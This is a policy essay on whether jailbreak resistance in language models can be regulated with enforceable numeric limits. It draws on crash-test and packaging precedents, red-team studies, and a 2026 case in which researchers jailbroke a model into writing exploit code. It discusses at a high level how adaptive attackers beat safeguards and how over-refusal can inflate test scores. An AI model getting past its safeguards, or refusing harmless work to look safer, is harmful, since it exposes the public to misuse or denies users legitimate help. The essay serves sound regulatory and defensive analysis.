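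For those models, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice that developers can sign to help show compliance. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most model evaluations, but that number applies to the testers' effort rather than the result.

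California's SB 53 could make a company's own number enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. If the developer promised in its framework that no known jailbreak would work on more than 1 percent of biological weapons requests, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law also doesn't require a number, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against including one.

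New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audits will add an outside check, though an auditor checking compliance with a vague framework may have little to measure. The federal government may go further. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls at six large AI companies were due by 31 January 2027. Until the government publishes them, the public can't tell whether they will include a limit on jailbreaks.

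### Why lawmakers chose processes, and the case for numbers

The stated reasons for preferring processes mostly concern how little is known. The EU code describes finding the best ways to make these models safe as an evolving challenge, and encourages developers to improve on current methods. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist.

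California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, arguing that rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable. An expert group he convened then recommended more transparency, partly to produce evidence that policymakers lacked, and SB 53 drew on its report. Newsom's reasoning is close to Coglianese and Crum's argument that AI changes too fast for uniform performance tests. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a number in a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set and revise one, as China's standards bodies have done.

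Supporters of numeric limits point out that without them, developers judge their own safeguards. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous one, which shows improvement but doesn't show whether the model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. It has published a voluntary Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. Every attack on the list is one that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard when they buy AI systems.

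A floor like this avoids the main objection from lawmakers because it relies on defences already in use. Failing it shows that the developer has neglected known defences, but FAR.AI stresses that passing does not certify that the model is secure.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should state how much risk of serious harm they would accept, as aviation regulators do, and that governments should eventually set the figure. But they considered current risk estimates too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. For now, they recommended using the risk figure to help set limits on what a model can do, and basing most decisions on those limits.

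## Which features of an enforceable number are missing for jailbreaks

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a leading language model off the market because of a jailbreak, although the government had no numeric standard to apply. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon then got past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

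The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and two weeks later CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a US think tank analysis, described the question as still open. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every weaker model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The government lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

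The government had a company to hold responsible and a remedy to use, but no agreed measurement or limit, so neither side could show the other was wrong.

### Eight features compared

Eight features made the older numbers enforceable. Jailbreak resistance already has two of them, regulators could obtain five more with enough work, and one is missing.

| Feature | Example from an older standard | State for jailbreaks | Reason |
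|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Head injury criterion | Obtainable | Testers can define a successful attack but don't yet agree on a definition |
| Standard instrument | Crash dummy built to detailed drawings | Obtainable | Laboratories can copy a software attacker exactly, though not a person |
| Conditions that fix everything material | Speed, temperature, seat position | Obtainable | A rule can fix the attacker's tools, knowledge and budget, but the test becomes less realistic |
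| Known variation | Twelve identical Chevrolets crashed by three laboratories | Obtainable | Laboratories would have to repeat one test on one version of a model |
| Stable relation between test and use | Each year's four-year-olds open bottles about equally well | Missing | Real attackers study the finished safeguards and change their methods |
| Decision rule | 80 percent agreement, with a confidence bound | Obtainable | A regulator can easily write one but can't easily justify the figure |
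| Responsible party | The carmaker | Present | The developer runs the model and its safeguards |
| Remedy | Recall | Present | The developer can fix the safeguards or suspend access |

The last two entries assume the developer hosts the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and whoever removes its safeguards may be impossible to find. Even for hosted models, a regulator has to hear about a failure before it can order a remedy. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that suppress publication, and developers with an incentive to play down what outsiders find.

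The definition of the quantity needs the most work. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists inconsistencies between studies, including different judges, small sets of requests, and comparisons of results from one attempt with results from many. A regulator could settle these by specifying the judge, the requests and the number of attempts. MLCommons already runs the same public attacks and the same judge on every model it tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the Act's wording partly to help officials develop the measurement methods that Article 15 calls for.

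A rule would also need to cover the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) points out that a model that refuses more will score better on an attack test but is not necessarily harder to break when it does engage. The filter that allowed Fable 5 to return to the market also blocked more harmless coding requests. The adult test for child-resistant bottles and China's 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals address the same problem.

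The product also changes often. In the same red-team study, attacks succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against a later minor update. With that update, the success rate of one low-effort method, a single persuasive message, rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent. A carmaker sells much the same car for years, so one crash test covers years of driving. A jailbreak test would have to be repeated for every update, which is expensive but possible when software does the testing.

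### The fixed-attacker dilemma

The missing feature is harder to supply, because a regulator can't make the test more repeatable without making it less like a real attack. The argument has five steps:

1. An enforceable test must fix whatever materially changes its result. Otherwise a developer can't predict what the regulator will find, which was the Sixth Circuit's objection to the loosely specified crash dummy.
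2. The attacker's skill, knowledge and budget materially change the result of a jailbreak test.
3. An enforceable jailbreak test must therefore fix the attacker.
4. A real attacker can study the finished safeguards and doesn't have to keep to the test's limits.
5. A test with a fixed attacker is therefore repeatable but predicts less about real attacks. A test that leaves the attacker free predicts more, but two laboratories can't expect the same result.

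Good evidence supports the second step. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one attacking and the other defending. They first retrained the attacking models not to refuse, then gave them up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge exam. Against any one target, success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Changing the attacker therefore matters at least as much in a jailbreak test as changing the stiffness of a dummy's neck does in a crash test.

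The fourth step is also well supported. Adaptive attackers have beaten so many defences that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers who know the defence. The one exception is a defence that would have taken too many resources to attack that way.

The first step is easier to dispute. It applies fully under self-certification, where the maker relies on the regulator getting the same test result. An agency that approves products before sale can tolerate a looser test, as the FDA does with viral culture and certification bodies do with smartcards. Such an agency could have skilled attackers try to jailbreak a model, then judge what they found. Its decisions would be somewhat less consistent between developers, who would have to trust its judgement.

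The fifth step depends on how well fixed attacks predict the success of adaptive ones. The measured gaps between them vary too much for a regulator to run a fixed test and multiply the result by a constant, such as two. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the highest success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones on one small model, but by only 11.5 percentage points on another model. For one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, the increase was more than 90 points.

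### A tree that chooses where to strike

If a carmaker strengthens 11 of the 12 zones on the outside of a car, and roadside trees hit every zone equally often, the car protects its driver in 11 out of 12 crashes, or about 92 percent. If a tree could inspect each approaching car and choose where to strike it, it would hit the weak zone every time, and the car would never protect its driver.

A test that struck zones at random would have correctly measured 92 percent for the same car. But when the tree can choose which zone to hit, the driver's safety depends on the weakest zone rather than on the average.

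One answer is to test all 12 zones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did something similar when it added the passenger's side to its small overlap test. This works for cars because their sides can be counted, but nobody can list all the ways to word a request to a language model. Known techniques already combine into more than 100 million attacks, and people may invent new techniques.

Imperfect safeguards are still worth having. In the tree example, finding the weak zone without knowing where it is takes six or seven collisions on average, and a limit of three collisions reduces the chance of finding it to one in four. Similarly, hiding how a filter works forces attackers to search for a weakness, and banning suspicious accounts limits their attempts. But if the first attacker to succeed shares the method, each of the others needs only one attempt.

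A developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model for every user at once, while the carmaker would have to recall its cars to strengthen the twelfth zone. How quickly the developer hears about a jailbreak and fixes it may therefore matter as much as how well the model did in tests before release.

### Objections from the older standards

Crash tests also simplify, using only a few dummies and barriers, and their scores predict road deaths only roughly. But drivers don't seek out the kinds of crash that the test omits. A carmaker may exploit the gap between the test and the road, as Volkswagen did with emissions, but a regulator can punish it for that. A jailbreak test has to cope with developers who might train for the test and also with attackers, whom the regulator doesn't control and who can look for what the test omits.

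Influenza viruses change after the test, but for new strains the FDA only requires makers to publish results, not to meet the 80 percent minimum. The rule is therefore a good precedent for renewing a test and publishing the results, but not for a limit that stays meaningful as the hazard changes.

Safes, smartcards and medicine bottles are a better precedent because people try to open them, and they show that a regulator can rate a product against a thinking opponent. The test for child-resistant packaging works because each new panel of children starts without knowing what the last one learned. A safe's rating is useful because a burglar has to attack each safe in person and in limited time. Neither condition holds for a jailbreak that anyone can copy. Smartcard evaluators do allow for copying, but they rely on judgement that a manufacturer certifying its own product could not easily predict.

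The last objection is that a fixed test can still remove the weakest products, and I think it is right.

FAR.AI's random attacks clearly separated the weakest of the leading models from the strongest. Timm and colleagues also compared random attacks with an expert's across ten combinations of model and subject, and the two sets of attacks produced almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.93). That comparison covers only the two weaker models and attacks chosen in advance. It suggests that a fixed test can identify poor safeguards, even if it can't distinguish good ones from excellent ones.

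### A standard attacker with a stated budget

A regulator could specify an attacker much as NHTSA specifies a crash-test dummy. The rule might name one open-weight model to write the attacks, one program to run it and one judge, and set the number of attempts at 1,000 per request. Any laboratory could download the same tools and repeat the test, so a developer could predict the regulator's result and work out a compliance margin.

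The relation between test and use would still be missing, and the test would become less representative over time. Developers could train their models to resist that one attacker, and their models would improve while the attacker stayed the same. Suppose the standard attacker succeeds on 40 percent of requests against this year's model and 5 percent against next year's. If real attackers have moved to a better attacking model by then and still succeed on 40 percent, the lower test figure doesn't reflect any improvement in use.

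Panfilov and colleagues expect any attacker of fixed ability, including a person, to become less effective as models improve. They also expect better open-weight models to endanger systems already in use. The first forecast may not hold for expert attackers, since the AI Security Institute found that a model's capability hardly predicts its resistance to attack.

The regulator could replace the standard attacker every year, but it would then have to reset the limit, since a 5 percent limit isn't equally strict against different attackers. NHTSA let carmakers choose between two crash-test dummies for about 11 years before it required the newer one, while a jailbreak regulator might have a few months to make a similar change.

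Human attackers would be more realistic. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people more skilled than the novices they stand in for, giving them at least the same resources and paying them well for success. The result should then overstate the danger from novices, which is safer than understating it. But results could vary between laboratories, because they would hire different people, and from year to year, because the same people would get better at the job.

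### Effort in place of a rate

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a structured argument that a model's risk stays below a stated threshold. It starts from the effort needed to get harmful answers instead of a success rate. Paid attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each attacker has after a given amount of work. Attackers who would have lost an account can continue, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new one to their recorded effort.

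The developer then converts time into risk. Suppose a novice is willing to spend 100 days on a weapon, and getting past the safeguards takes 60 of them. The novice has the same chance of success as someone who spent 40 days with an unprotected model. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. The expected damage per year is:

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

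With ten attempts a year, a 0.3 percent chance of success for each and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If the chance without the model would have been 0.1 percent, the expected damage would have been $10 million, so the model adds $20 million. If someone then posts a working jailbreak, the 60 days shrink to almost nothing, the average chance rises to 2 percent, and the model adds $190 million.

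Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release, and correct the problem within a month if risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In their example simulation, risk took about three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a novice needs a long time to complete a serious project. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that take only days to carry out.

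Unlike an attack success rate, this method gives a regulator a reason to care about the number. But most of its inputs are expert estimates, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It probably would not meet the 1972 definition of an objective test. An agency that approves products before sale could still use it, as the FAA uses calculated failure rates. The FAA can check an assumed failure rate against service records, though, and catastrophic misuse is too rare to produce such records.

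*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in computing operations, which two laboratories can count in the same way. The study omits attacks that optimise against the defence, treats all jailbreaks as equally serious and does not capture practical limits such as computer memory. A count of operations is therefore easier to enforce than a count of expert hours, but it is a less direct measure of the danger the law is meant to reduce.

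### Secret tests that a regulator renews

A regulator could keep a bank of attacks secret, replace part of it every few months and run the test itself. Developers could not train on the exact attacks, and the replacements would cover new techniques. FAR.AI already works partly this way. It leaves the details of successful jailbreaks out of its public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers.

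Secrecy makes it harder to give developers fair notice, and NHTSA lost the 1998 seat belt case because it had not given fair notice. The regulator could reduce the problem by publishing how it builds the bank, how many attacks of each type it uses and how it scores the answers, and keeping only the wording of the attacks secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an easier task because it can tell plants the details of its hypothetical attacker while withholding them from the public.

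A secret bank of test attacks also loses its secrecy through use, because attacks on a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. The regulator could keep the attacks secret by running the model on its own computers, but it might then not be testing the account bans and monitoring that protect the real service.

Scores from different banks are also hard to compare. A model that fails on 2 percent of the attacks in a March bank may be less resistant than one that fails on 3 percent in September, if the September attacks are stronger. Exam boards handle this by repeating some questions, and a regulator could run a few older models through both banks. If an unchanged model fails on 4 percent of the old bank and 8 percent of the new one, the new bank is about twice as hard for that model, though perhaps not for others. Even a well-calibrated bank contains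 only attacks written in advance, so it doesn't test resistance to an attacker who adjusts to each refusal.

### A numeric floor with process duties

A law could use a number only to exclude weak safeguards, and use process requirements for the rest. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is the most developed candidate for the number. In its three-stage test, an attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least half of 8 requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on 75 percent of the full set of 72.

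A rule that allowed no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks would reliably catch the worst models. A model would almost never pass if 1.8 percent of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, which is the rate FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a model would pass about 37 percent of the time, even though that rate would mean 100,000 universal jailbreaks in a set of 100 million attacks. The rule would therefore work as a minimum standard, but passing it would not show that a model was secure.

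The text would need revision before a court could apply it. The standard calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against jailbreaks that are known or "readily discoverable", and a developer and a regulator could argue over both phrases. It also defines a universal attack inconsistently, as one that works on more than 75 percent of requests in one passage and at least 75 percent in another, so an attack that works on exactly 54 of the 72 requests would meet only one definition. An attack that works on 53 meets neither, so a model could be vulnerable to hundreds of such attacks and still pass. A regulator could fix the disputable phrases and the inconsistent definition by editing the text, and could address attacks just below the threshold by also limiting the average success rate.

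The process duties would cover what the floor leaves out. The developer would have to let independent experts attack each new version adaptively, accept reports from outsiders, and fix the problems either group finds. Some of these duties can have numeric limits, such as a minimum of expert hours or a maximum number of days to fix a serious jailbreak, and an auditor can check both from records.

A deadline that depends on how serious a jailbreak is requires a severity scale. In July 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels. As in the Frontier Model Forum's scale, the score rises with added capability, breadth and ease of use. It also rises with how easily an attacker can find the jailbreak. Assessors may raise the level at their discretion but may not lower it.

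Capability is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it means the same behaviour can stop being a violation from one year to the next.

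Who does the scoring also matters. CNAS proposes four similar criteria but wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce and assess each jailbreak. That seems better than leaving the scoring to developers, who would be assessing their own failures.

Of the four remedies, this combination looks the most workable. It still doesn't measure how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts, and expert hours can become a formality if the experts are unskilled. But a regulator can check what each of its numbers measures, and none depends on predicting what attackers will do next year.

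### How much risk to allow

A regulator can set a floor without deciding how much harm is acceptable, but a safety case needs that figure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the resulting definitions largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are too vague to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most of them use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 10 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance with probabilities.

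*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it. For each type of attack, the method multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compares the totals with and without AI. If AI raised 1,000 attempts with a 2 percent success rate to 1,500 with a 3 percent rate, and each success cost $1 million, expected harm would rise from $20 million to $45 million. The method then adjusts for how openly the developer releases the model.

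Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A rule that let a model add 1 percent to that damage could therefore allow anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative and, in line with the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, do not use the result to decide whether a company may release a model. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

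Others object mainly to who chooses the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and who thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and public institutions should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper bound of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends that many groups take part in setting thresholds, and that the thresholds include a safety margin for uncertainty.

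Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but their point applies equally to a jailbreak limit: the thresholds developers publish are choices about how much danger other people should bear. A legislature has a better claim to make those choices. It could adopt a figure like Starr's now, but for biological misuse, nobody could yet show whether a particular model was above or below it.
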